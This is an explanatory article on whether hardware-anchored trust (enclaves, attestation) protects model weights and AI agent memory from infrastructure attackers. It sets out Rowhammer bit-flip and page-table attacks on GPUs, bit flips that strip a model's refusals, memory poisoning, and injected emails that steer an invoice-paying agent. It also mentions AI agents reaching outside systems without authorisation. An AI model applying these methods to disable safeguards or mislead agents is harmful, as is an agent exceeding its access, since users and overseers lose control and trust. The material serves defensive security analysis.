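# Can Hardware-Anchored Trust Protect Model Weights and Agent Memory from Attacks on the Infrastructure?

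## Where weights and agent memory sit, and who can reach them

Hardware-anchored trust bases a program's protection on the processor instead of the software around it. The processor isolates part of the machine's memory, so that other software on the machine should be unable to read or change it, and signs a statement identifying the code it has loaded there. The industry calls this confidential computing and uses it mainly to run sensitive work on machines that belong to somebody else. In artificial intelligence, it is meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It is also meant to protect the memory of an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task, calls tools such as email or a payment system, and keeps notes for later. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential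 computing for agents, cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% reported using the technology in production and another 57% reported piloting or testing it.

Narayan, Singh and Baskar (2026) argue in *The Chronos Vulnerability*, a short paper about poisoned memories, that the final line of defence for agents has to be hardware. They review several defences that check an agent's plans against rules or compare its memories with one another, and point out that all of these are software. Such defences become irrelevant, they argue, if an attacker can alter "the memory pointers or weights at the infrastructure level".

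The paper doesn't test this claim experimentally, and its threat model assumes an attacker with no access to the weights or the agent's database, so the claim concerns an attacker the paper doesn't otherwise study. The claim could still be right, because a program that checks an agent's memory reads its own code and data from the machine's memory, and whoever can rewrite that memory can rewrite the check. But calling software defenses "irrelevant" goes too far. An attacker who can flip a few bits, with little control over which ones, is much weaker than one who can rewrite any byte, and a filter for forged emails is useful whoever runs the server. Even where software fails, hardware won't necessarily hold, because it would have to resist the same attacker, and the vendors say plainly that it does not resist some attackers.

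### An agent that pays invoices

To test the claim, suppose a company rents a GPU server from a cloud provider and runs a language model on it. The model has 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, which take up 70 GB, or 5.6 × 10^11 bits. It drives an agent that reads invoices as they arrive by email, checks them against its records on each supplier, and pays them. The agent stores these records between sessions, and they contain bank account numbers, past payments, and who approved what.

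Models of this kind are common. NVIDIA made *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* by cutting most of the weights in Meta's open model from 16 bits to 8, which roughly halved the space the model takes on disk and on the GPU. A sizing guide from the server maker Lenovo adds 20% for other data the GPU must hold, which would bring the example to 84 GB.

The weights start as a file on a disk or in cloud storage. To start the service, software reads the file into the server's ordinary memory (CPU memory) and then copies it to the GPU's memory. Weights from cloud storage are often copied to a local disk first, according to NVIDIA's introduction to one of its loading tools. The ordinary cloud disk in NVIDIA's tests delivered about 1 GiB per second, so 70 GB would take a little over a minute to load. The copy on the GPU stays there for as long as the service runs, and every answer depends on it.

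The same weights exist in several places, and different people can access each copy. If an attacker alters the file on disk, the server reloads the altered weights at every restart, while a change in GPU memory lasts only until the server next loads a clean file.

Agent memory is more scattered. It includes the working context, meaning the text the model has in front of it: its instructions, the invoice, the steps so far. As the model processes this text it builds a cache of it, usually called the KV cache. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and keeps them so that later tokens can refer back. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, works out the size for Llama 3.1 70B:

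2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

At the model's full context of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 42.95 GB. Cutting the weights to 8 bits doesn't shrink the cache, which stays at 16 bits unless the operator chooses otherwise. One long session of the invoice agent can therefore take up more than 60% as much memory as the 8-bit weights.

NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory according to MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*. The weights and one full-length session fit into that, but a second session does not. The serving software must then either discard the second cache and recompute it later, or move it somewhere cheaper, such as a storage server across the network. MinIO sells storage for this purpose and has a reason to stress the problem, but anyone can check its arithmetic. With 128 sessions of 65,536 tokens each, the caches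 need 2.5 TiB, and a server with eight H200s has about 0.9 TiB left once it has loaded a 16-bit version of the model. When a busy deployment moves caches off the GPU, protection limited to GPU memory no longer covers them.

Records that last between sessions are usually stored in a database, often one that finds entries by similarity of meaning. When an invoice arrives, the agent's software fetches the supplier's record from disk into CPU memory and places it in the context, and the model turns it into cache on the GPU. New records take the reverse path. Forough and colleagues sketch a protected agent in which external storage and the systems that search it are outside the protected boundary, or only partly inside. Narayan and colleagues note that the agent uses whatever it retrieves as a premise for its next step, without checking where it came from.

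### The layers underneath

The agent and the serving software make up the top layer, the application. Below them, an operating system divides memory among programs. On a rented server, this operating system normally runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer where the customer has full control. The next layer is the provider's hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Below that is firmware, the code stored in the machine's chips that starts and configures them before any operating system loads. The processor is at the bottom. The host consists of the hypervisor, operating system and firmware beneath the rented virtual machine, together with the people who run them.

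On an ordinary server, each layer can read and overwrite the memory of the layers above it. A hypervisor has to manage the memory of its virtual machines, and until recently customers trusted the provider not to misuse that access.

The GPU has a similar stack, which *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA's cards. User programs run with the least privilege. A driver in the operating system's kernel allocates GPU memory and keeps each program's data separate. A small separate processor on the card runs NVIDIA's firmware and manages the device. The driver and the card exchange data directly through memory, so a compromised GPU can become a way into the host computer.

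### Two kinds of pointer

Narayan and colleagues don't define the "memory pointers" in their claim, and the word has two meanings here.

At machine level, a pointer is an entry in a page table. Programs use virtual memory addresses, and the processor or GPU looks up each one in a table to find the data's physical location. According to Lin and colleagues, an NVIDIA GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, alongside the data. Each entry holds a physical location and a few flags, such as whether the page is read-only and whether it is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. Ordinary allocations use 2 MB pages, with 16 bytes of table for each page. At that size, about 33,000 entries, or roughly half a megabyte, can locate all 70 GB of the example's weights.

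The entries that locate a model's weights in GPU memory take up only half a megabyte. If an attacker alters one, the model reads its weights from the wrong place, even though the weights themselves are undamaged. Lin and colleagues used such a change to take control of the whole GPU memory, though on a workstation card with error correction switched off.

For an agent, a pointer is a reference to a stored record. The entry for a supplier might say that its bank details are in record 88213. If an attacker changes that number to 88214, the agent pays another supplier's account, although both records are genuine. The phrase "at the infrastructure level" suggests that Narayan and colleagues meant page tables, but their table of memory types also lists "link corruption" as a weakness of stored facts, which sounds more like the supplier example.

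In both cases, a check of content alone misses the change, because the hash of the weights file still matches and the signature on record 88214 is still valid. A defence has to cover the link to the file or record as well as its content.

### Enclave, root of trust, measurement, attestation

An enclave, often called a trusted execution environment, is a protected region of memory and the code that runs in it. The host runs the machine but should be unable to read or change the enclave. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, requires that hardware enforce such an environment and that it be attested. An enclave can be as small as one process or as large as a whole virtual machine, and some GPUs can now be part of one. A whole virtual machine is the natural choice for the invoice agent because the company can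 move its existing software in with few changes. The email system, the bank and probably the database remain outside the enclave.

The root of trust is the key and the first code that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Every later check depends on it, and none can test it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements that look exactly like true ones. Forough and colleagues state four assumptions behind their threat model, the first being that the hardware root of trust behaves according to its specification.

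A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into an enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes. A matching measurement shows that the enclave started with exactly the software someone approved. It covers only what went into the hash, so if the 70 GB of weights arrive from storage after the enclave has started, they need a separate check. A match also doesn't show that the approved software is trustworthy. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training will still pass attestation and run unaltered inside the enclave.

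In attestation, the hardware signs a report of an enclave's measurements so that a remote party can check them. The usual terms come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" judges the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. In the example, the relying party would be whoever holds the key to the encrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes this arrangement, in which the model's provider ships encrypted weights and a key service releases the key only to a machine whose evidence matches the provider's policy. The French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, cautions that mature software for tying attestation to the delivery of secrets is still lacking,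 and concludes that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

### Four properties that a claim of protection can mean

"The weights are protected" can mean at least four things, and a product may deliver one of them without the others.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. For the company, this covers the suppliers' bank details, and also the weights if the weights are secret.

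Integrity means that nobody can change the data without detection. Encryption does not automatically provide it. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted record can still overwrite it with noise, and unless something checks the record, the software will decrypt the noise and use it.

Freshness means that the data read back is the latest version written. Suppose a supplier changes banks in March and the agent records the new account. If the host then rolls the disk back to a copy from February, every record on it is still genuine and correctly encrypted and signed, so the agent pays the old account. Running the agent in an enclave does not prevent this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes how an enclave's operator could interrupt the enclave and return it to an earlier checkpoint, erasing whatever the agent had learned since. Forough and colleagues also list resistance to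 rollback among the properties that confidential computing does not guarantee without additional mechanisms.

Vendors do not promise availability, which means that the service runs when its owner needs it. As NVIDIA acknowledges, the provider can still power the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it. For an agent that pays bills, the usual result is a late payment, but a host that can choose when to stop the agent has some influence over what the agent does.

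The Chronos claim is about integrity, while vendors mostly promise confidentiality. NVIDIA says its design protects against administrators reading memory, attackers copying unencrypted weights from a disk, key extraction, and debugging tools attached to the workload. Of these, only the debugging tools could plausibly involve changes to data. In summary, it says people with privileged access to the infrastructure shouldn't be able to *see* weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal platform control. The hardware may well protect integrity too, but a buyer who needs that has to look for a separate statement.

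### Six attackers

The next table lists who could attack the invoice agent. The middle columns describe what each attacker could do on a server without an enclave, and the last column shows whether enclaves are meant to stop it.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Can replay | Do enclaves aim to stop this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant running code on the same GPU | Traces of others' work, through timing or leftover data; all GPU memory after corrupting a page table | Single bits, on memory that is open to Rowhammer; all GPU memory after corrupting a page table | Data it copied earlier, once it can write to others' memory | In part; leaks through timing and similar signals remain |
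| The host's administrator | The virtual machine's memory, its disks, its unencrypted traffic | All of these | Old disk snapshots and checkpoints of the whole machine | Reading and changing, yes; replay only with extra machinery; shutdown, no |
| Whoever controls the firmware | Everything the administrator can | The same, plus the code that starts the layers above | The same, plus older firmware with known holes | Yes, if the verifier checks the firmware version |
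| A person at the machine | Disks, and data travelling between processor and memory | The same data, by adding or swapping parts | Recorded memory contents | Mostly not |
| An insider at the model's builder | The weights before encryption | The weights and the software shipped with them, before anyone measures them | An older release that still has valid approval | No |
| The chip maker or its supply chain | Potentially everything in the enclave | The root of trust itself | Any earlier state, with a valid-looking report | No; the design assumes that they are honest |

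Researchers disagree about how dangerous another tenant on the same hardware is. Forough and colleagues sort attackers into four classes of increasing strength and rank the compromised neighbouring tenant second weakest. In their description, it mounts side-channel attacks, inferring secrets from timing, shared caches or data left behind in GPU memory. But Lin and colleagues started with an ordinary user program on a shared GPU and gained write access to all of the GPU's memory, then full control of the host computer. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. *GPUThor* (2026) also assumes an unprivileged user on a time-shared cloud GPU, so this assumption is becoming standard.

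The example server is probably not exposed to these particular attacks, however. Both papers concern cards with GDDR6 memory, which are common in workstations and in some clouds. Lin and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the stacked memory (HBM) in server-class GPUs, which a 70 GB model would normally run on. Their paper also does not cover technologies that divide one such GPU among several virtual machines. A company can remove this attacker almost entirely by renting whole, unshared GPUs, but this costs more.

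Confidential computing exists to protect against the administrator. Forough and colleagues call this class of attacker the malicious infrastructure operator, who controls the hypervisor, the management software and the physical hardware configuration. The table splits the class into three because the defences differ. An enclave can protect code from the hypervisor, but it can protect code from bad firmware only if someone checks which firmware the machine runs. Vendors mostly promise no protection against a person with tools, time and physical access to the machine. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, and Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk.

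"The administrator" may be a dishonest employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's password or broken out of another customer's virtual machine. The intruder could also be an AI agent, since agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026.

An insider at the model's builder can change the weights without touching the server, before anyone encrypts, hashes or signs them. Every later check then confirms that the altered weights arrived intact. NVIDIA's exclusions include both a malicious software image from the model provider and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. The administrator deserves more attention than he usually gets, because although he can't alter the enclave, he decides which enclaves receive the keys and could approve one he controls.

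A company can't run the example without trusting at least one chip maker, which isn't true of the other parties. It can choose which manufacturer to trust, and can limit the damage somewhat by not relying on a single one.

### Theft, alteration and false text

Three kinds of attack run together in discussions of this subject, and they call for different defences.

Stealing weights means copying them, so the model keeps working as before and the loss falls on its owner. The file is 70 GB, so a thief must move a lot of data. Encryption is the obvious defense. If the company in the example runs an openly published model, there is little to steal.

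Altering a model's weights changes what it does for the people who rely on it, and models with public weights are vulnerable too. An attacker may need to change very little, and the owner may not notice for some time. Encryption helps only if it is combined with an integrity check.

An attacker can feed an agent false text without any access to the infrastructure, by sending an email, publishing a web page or talking to the agent as an ordinary user. The text enters through inputs the agent is meant to read. The Chronos paper is mainly about this kind of attack, though it ends by discussing hardware. Narayan and colleagues describe attacks in which normal users planted false memories using only queries, and cite an earlier result in which poisoning less than 0.1% of the data was enough to corrupt an agent. A planted record can stay in memory for weeks before an innocent request retrieves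 it.

Hardware can do almost nothing about this, because an enclave keeps the host away from the agent's context but doesn't stop false text that arrives through the agent's ordinary inputs. Forough and colleagues put the effects of such text outside the protection of confidential computing, because in an agent the data helps to decide what the program does next. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes the same problem with a chip that holds signing keys and never releases them. Nobody can steal the key, but once the agent has an open session, the chip signs requests that came from injected text as well as those the operator intended. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that software must check each request against the operator's stated intent before it reaches the hardware. That is awkward for the Chronos argument, because in their design the hardware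 depends on the software above it.

These attacks could all lead the agent to send the supplier's payment to the wrong bank account. A forged email can persuade the agent to record a new account. An administrator can edit the stored record on the disk or, without editing any record, restore an old disk that lists an account the administrator now controls. Someone who has altered the weights might get the agent to misread a correct record, though steering a model to one chosen account number would take far more precision than damaging it. In each case the log shows a payment that the agent made in the normal way.

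An enclave with integrity checks would stop the edit, and with some rollback protection it would also stop the old disk. It would stop the altered weights if they were altered on the host, but not if they were altered at the builder. It would not stop the email, and would afterwards protect the false account number just as it would a true one. A control on the payment itself would help against the email, such as calling the supplier on a known number before the first transfer to any new account.

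## What tampering with weights and pointers does

An attacker without permission to write to the model's memory can sometimes still change it, usually by flipping single bits. The effect depends mainly on which bit flips. Most flips would go unnoticed, but a few ruin the model or remove its refusals, and a flipped bit in a page table can give the attacker control of the machine.

### How much one bit is worth

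An 8-bit integer weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 that the software multiplies by a scale shared by many weights. If the scale is 0.002, a stored 9 stands for 0.018. Flipping the lowest bit turns the 9 into an 8, and the weight becomes 0.016. The highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns the 9 into −119 and the weight into −0.238. The new weight has the wrong sign and about thirteen times the original magnitude, but it's still within the range the format allows.

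Floating-point weights have no such limit. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on removing a model's refusals by flipping bits, gives a 16-bit example. The format has one bit for the sign, ten for the digits and five for the exponent, the power of two that sets the number's size. The example weight is −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2^−4. Flipping one of the digit bits changes it to −1.875 × 2^−4, about −0.117, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to −1.75 × 2^12, which is −7,168.

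Any weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit can make almost every weight in a model 65,536 times larger. The invoice company's model may be exposed too, because NVIDIA's FP8 version of Llama uses floating-point weights. In the usual 8-bit floating-point format, which has four exponent bits, the same flip multiplies a weight by 256, taking 0.109 to 28.

One such weight can dominate a layer's output. Each output is a sum of several thousand products of a weight and an input. With 8,000 products, inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.1 with mixed signs, the sum typically has a magnitude of roughly 9. Changing one weight to −7,168 shifts it by about 7,000. Later layers then work from the wrong value, and the error recurs with every token because the model reuses the same weights.

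The integer flip is milder. With typical weights of 0.02, the sum is about 1.8 and the flip shifts it by 0.256, which probably has little effect on the model's output. But some inputs inside a language model are far larger than the rest. If the damaged weight multiplies an input a hundred times the usual size, the shift is about 26.

Flipping 25 of the example's 5.6 × 10^11 bits changes one bit in 22 billion. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrupting bits at random does not disrupt a language model, citing its own initial tests and earlier work. Its main experiments used 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and 16-bit floating point may be less tolerant because one bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit. In any of these formats, an attacker who can flip only a few bits has to choose which ones.

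### Finding the bits that matter

Coalson and colleagues search for bits to flip on their own copy of the model. They use gradients to estimate how much a small change in each weight would move the output towards the behaviour they want, then try each bit of the most promising weights separately. They keep the best flip and repeat the search on the altered model. They cannot pick all the bits at once, because two flips that each help alone may not help together. For a model with 7 billion weights, finding 25 bits this way would have taken about 177 days on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. Their shortcuts reduced that to about 9 days.

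The search target also matters. When they only pushed models to begin with "Sure, here is", some then refused anyway and others repeated "sure" endlessly. So they used full harmful answers, written by models without safety training, as the target instead.

The tests covered ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits, and 159 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 9% of the requests before any change and 90% after 5 to 25 bit flips. The largest, Llama 3 70B, went from 8% to 98% with 18 flips, and its average score on general benchmarks fell by 2.6 points. Another method, which edits 23.4 billion of the same model's weights, reached 94%. Larger models were not clearly harder to attack. More safety training helped a little. The attack took 5 to 20 flips on the models with the least safety training and 13 to 25 on the others.

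The attacker in these tests knows every weight, which is realistic when a company runs an open model. Attacks with partial knowledge also work to some extent. Flipping bits found on one version of the Tulu 3 model made a more heavily trained version comply 70% of the time. The rate fell to 20% between two versions of Vicuna that share a design but were built from different base models.

Almalky and colleagues claim that an attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, the published plan of its layers, and can find the weights to attack using a public model that shares it. They look for the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, which in Llama 2 7B is the second. They score each weight in that layer by its size times the size of its usual inputs, and they always flip the top bit. They report that this works on six open models in 8-bit and 4-bit form, and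 that the vulnerable positions stay the same after fine-tuning. If so, the attack would also work against an owner who fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result secret. The Vicuna result is a reason to doubt that it would work on a model trained from scratch with the same architecture, although Coalson and colleagues tried to disable refusals, while Almalky and colleagues mostly tried to cause general damage or force a fixed answer.

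Other attacks need even fewer flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flip made models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families score below random guessing on two standard tests, in both 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point form. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large values wouldn't catch it. *BitHydra* (2025) aims to raise the cost of running a model. One to four flips kept models from ending their answers, and on one model with 8 billion weights, the answers to all 100 test prompts ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

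For the company paying invoices, a collapse is better than a plausible wrong answer, because somebody will notice it. *TFL* (2026), a paper on targeted bit flips, describes an earlier attack called SilentStriker that makes a model answer wrongly in fluent, natural language. Almalky and colleagues also define a targeted attack that pushes every input towards one chosen answer. That is the attack to worry about if the agent asks its model to label each invoice "pay" or "hold", and it is simpler than making the model write a particular account number.

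All these results concern what a model does once particular bits have changed. For their ten-model test, Coalson and colleagues assumed, as many earlier papers had, that an attacker could flip any chosen bit. Almalky and colleagues rely on earlier work for the flipping itself. In real memory, an attacker has far less choice about which bits to flip.

### Making the flips in real memory

Rowhammer works because memory chips store each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory regularly refreshes every row of cells. Reading a row slightly drains the neighbouring rows, and a program that reads it often enough between refreshes can flip a bit in one of them. Manufacturers add a defence that detects frequently read rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers hide the rows they are using for the attack among decoys.

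Researchers had been flipping bits in ordinary computer memory by repeatedly accessing its rows for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did the same to a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*. They attacked an RTX A6000 with error correction switched off. This is a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 accesses to a row within one 23-millisecond refresh period. About 30 hours on each of four memory banks (blocks of a chip that work independently) produced eight flips in total.

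The researchers moved a victim's model around in memory so that a weak cell fell on a different weight each time, made 50 attempts per model, and kept the worst result. Two of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and flipping that bit cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71% to below 0.1%. Two others lined up with mantissa bits, and accuracy didn't measurably change. Flipping the top exponent bit did severe damage in almost any weight, and after eight attempts the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average. The classifiers are much smaller than a language model, so this doesn't directly contradict Almalky and colleagues, but it suggests that their remark about random flips holds less well for floating point.

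Coalson and colleagues then tried their own attack on the same type of card. This test builds on GPUHammer, so it came after the paper's first version. They first mapped which cells would flip, then searched only for weights that could sit on those cells. With two weak locations, they made five language models comply with 69% to 91% of harmful requests.

The attack relied on three assumptions about the platform. The attacker's program took turns on the GPU with the victim's. The memory software immediately gave freed space to the next program that requested memory, so the attacker could choose where the victim's weights would land. The platform also moved idle jobs out to main memory and back, so the attacker could use the same weak cells again. Even so, the attack could reach only weights within about 2 MB of the beginning or end of a layer.

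### Why a pointer is worse than a weight

A flipped bit in a weight changes one number, but a flipped bit in a page table entry changes where the GPU looks for a whole 2 MB page, which holds about two million of the example's weights. In GPUBreach, the first attack to corrupt page tables and reach the host with the host's usual defences on, Lin and colleagues found flips that moved an entry's target by between 16 MB and 32 GB.

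Rather than misdirect someone else's model, the attackers corrupted an entry in their own program's page table so that it pointed to another page of page tables. Their program could then rewrite those tables as ordinary data and point itself at any address on the card. Nine of the 34 flips on six banks were in a suitable position, or about one usable flip for every three hours of searching. The attack itself took under 20 seconds.

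The attackers had difficulty getting a table onto a weak spot because NVIDIA's driver first puts the tables in an area away from users' data. The driver uses the common pool only when that area is full, so they had to fill it before steering a new table into place. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver could keep the tables permanently apart, or that the hardware could attach a cryptographic check to each entry, which they say would stop the attack completely.

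An attacker who can write anywhere in memory doesn't need weak cells. Such an attacker can change any chosen bit, as Coalson and colleagues assumed in their ten-model test, and isn't limited to 25 bits. For a shared card, their 98% result on a model of 70 billion weights is then more relevant than the 69% to 91% from real memory, which understates the danger.

An attacker can also damage a model without changing its weights, so a checksum of the weights would still match. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while its code was in GPU memory. The library had 5,436 candidate branches. A thousand random tries found nothing useful, but a systematic search found the right branch in fewer than 100 test runs. The change cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time stayed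 within 7% of normal.

Reading GPU memory is just as easy. They copied a small language model of roughly 16 GB out of it in about a minute and a half. At that speed, copying the example's 70 GB would take less than seven minutes.

Finally, they extended the attack from the card to the computer. Many machines use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. It did not stop the attack, because the GPU legitimately shares some memory with its driver, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. One forged message gave them a root shell, meaning full control of the operating system. The driver flaw does not depend on the card, but the reviewers who accepted the paper noted that the team had shown real bit flips and a complete takeover on only one GPU.

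Two other groups published page-table attacks at about the same time. GDDRHammer alters the last level of the page table, and GeForge alters the directory one step above it, according to the Schneier on Security blog post *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both reach the host only if the IOMMU is off, which *GPUThor* describes as a common default on Ubuntu Linux. The counts below, which *GPUThor* compiled from each group's paper, all come from an RTX A6000 with error correction off.

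| Attack | Flips per GB | What it corrupts | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Model weights | Image classifiers fail |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Page directory | Host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Page table | Host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Page table | Host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Page table | Host, even with error correction on |

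### The cached context and the agent's records

These attacks targeted weights, program code, cryptographic keys and page tables. None was designed to corrupt the model's cache of its context, so what follows is inferred rather than measured.

The cache is usually in 16-bit floating point, so flipping the top exponent bit has the same effect on a cached number as on a weight. The cache is also a large target, at about 3.4 × 10^11 bits for one full-length session. But the attacker can't search for the best bits in advance, because the numbers depend on the invoice and the records the agent has fetched. The damage also ends with the session, except in the cache for text that opens every session, such as the agent's instructions. Serving software often computes that part once and reuses it, so an error there would affect every invoice until the software rebuilt it.

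Someone with write access to all GPU memory wouldn't need bit flips for this. In principle, they could replace the cached form of an invoice with one computed from different text. The email, the stored record and the weights would all be correct, but the model would be processing the replacement.

The server's ordinary memory, which the agent's stored records pass through, is often much easier to attack. Researchers have reported up to 550,000 bit flips per GB on DDR4, a common type. One flip can send the agent to record 22677 instead of record 88213. But an attacker would have to flip the bit during the short time the record number is in memory, and the number would have to be in a weak cell. The page tables in the same memory are a more useful target.

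### What error correction stops

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. GPUThor infers from the memory's behaviour that the A6000 keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. Within each such group, the hardware repairs a single flipped bit, and detects two flipped bits but can't repair them. Three flips can look like one, in which case the hardware wrongly flips a fourth, healthy bit and continues as if the data were correct.

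Error correction would have repaired all eight of GPUHammer's bit flips because each was isolated, and in July 2025 NVIDIA recommended switching it on. GPUThor came from the same University of Toronto group a year later. Earlier attacks accessed decoy rows about as often as the rows that caused the flips, but GPUThor concentrates on the latter, accessing each about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

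With error correction off, the researchers counted about 72,000 flips per GB on an RTX A4000, 75,000 on an A4500, 114,000 on an A6000 and 377,000 on an A5000. They found about 188,600 flips in total across sixteen banks, four on each card. Of these, 387 pairs and two triples each fell within a single 16-byte group. By that count, error correction would have repaired more than 99% of the flips.

The GPUThor researchers could test with error correction on only one of their four cards, the A6000, which they owned. The other three were cloud rentals, and the provider offered no way to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore goes further than the tests when it reports that the attack takes over the host from all four cards with error correction enabled. On the A6000, hammering four banks produced 94 errors that the hardware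 detected but couldn't repair, and one that it silently miscorrected.

A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The group could cause about one such error an hour, which at typical repair times means about five and a half hours of downtime a day.

Detection also comes too late, because programs already running on the GPU can keep using the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds after the hardware reports the error. If the damage is in a page table, that is long enough to write to the host's memory. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a usable place, and the group used these to get root access on a machine with the IOMMU off. They also used the silent error to get root access with the IOMMU on.

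A single silent error in four banks is enough for an attacker. Preparation took four days, and the attack took under two minutes. For the attack with error correction on, the group assumed that the attacker was the card's only user. The result therefore shows that an ordinary program can take over the machine it runs on, but not that one cloud customer can attack another on a protected card.

### Which cards are affected, and what NVIDIA advises

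Researchers have produced real bit flips on the four workstation cards and, in the GeForge work, on an RTX 3060, a consumer card on which Schneier on Security reports 1,171 flips. All five cards use GDDR6 memory. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with stacked memory (HBM), or on a laptop RTX 3080. GPUThor produced none on the A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or NVIDIA's newer Ada-generation workstation cards. Each of those tests covered 1 GB of the card's memory.

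The company's H200 also uses HBM. It is debatable how reassuring the lack of known flips is. In 2025 the A6000 yielded 16 flips per GB, and a year later better access patterns had raised that rate about 7,000-fold on the same type of card. Researchers with special test equipment have also flipped bits in HBM2, an older kind of stacked memory, after about 20,000 accesses to a row. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice lists several generations as possibly affected, including Hopper, the H200's generation.

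Data-centre cards have some advantages. From the A100 onwards, they can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to bring down the whole card but doesn't protect against silent errors. Newer memory types, including HBM3, also have error correction inside the chip, but researchers have already got past a similar design in DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers. Lin and colleagues list their attack's effect on a GPU in confidential mode as unknown.

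After GPUThor, NVIDIA advised keeping error correction and the IOMMU on, watching the card's error reports, and restricting untrusted programs, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. Restricting untrusted programs probably matters most for a company on shared GDDR6 cards. Error correction still removes the great majority of flips, but it uses about 6% of the memory and slows these cards by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. A jump in corrected errors is a good sign of hammering, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent errors don't trigger the alarms for uncorrectable ones.

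The GPUThor group told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August, and the paper followed four days later. The Next Web reports that no patch exists and that the researchers say none is possible without new hardware. They are holding back the attack code until 15 November 2026. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is already public.

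## What software checks catch and where they stop

A company without special hardware can still use software to check for tampering. It would probably start by hashing the weights when the server loads them, then recheck them while the model runs, and then sign and trace the agent's records.

### Hashing the weights at load

Before loading the model, the server computes a cryptographic hash of the weights file and compares it with a value from the model's builder. The check catches tampering on the disk and corrupted downloads. A processor core can hash very roughly 1 to 2 GB per second, about as fast as the example's disk delivers the file, so the check adds little time to a load that already takes over a minute.

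A hash check is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected hash. If that hash is stored in the same folder as the weights, anyone who can edit one can edit the other. A signature from the builder avoids this, as long as the company got the builder's public key through a separate channel. If a program hashes the file and then reopens it to load it, the host can supply a different file the second time, so the program should hash the bytes it copies into memory.

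Even a careful software hash check is reliable only if the operating system, hypervisor and firmware are uncompromised, because any of them can alter the hashing program or change the data after the check. The software also doesn't recheck the copy in GPU memory, which is the copy that Rowhammer attacks corrupted.

The hash also covers only the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a paper on proving a model's output, lists other things one must specify to identify a model exactly, including the tokenizer version (the tokenizer is the table that splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing the next token, and the serving software version. An attacker who swaps the tokenizer changes the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the weights.

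### Rechecking the weights while the model runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks a model while it runs on a phone or similar device, to catch a reseller who has replaced the approved model with another. Before shipping, the manufacturer adjusts each layer slightly so that secret test inputs produce a hidden signature of about 20 bits in that layer's output. The checker runs in an enclave on the device. By default, every 100 tokens it has a few randomly chosen layers copied into the enclave, runs them on the stored test inputs and compares the signatures. Any mismatch resets the device.

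Running the whole model inside the enclave took about six to seven times as long per token as running it outside. The sampled check added 8% to 9%.

The price of sampling is that a check can miss. If the attacker has altered t of M layers and the checker samples k of them, the probability that one check finds nothing is

C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)

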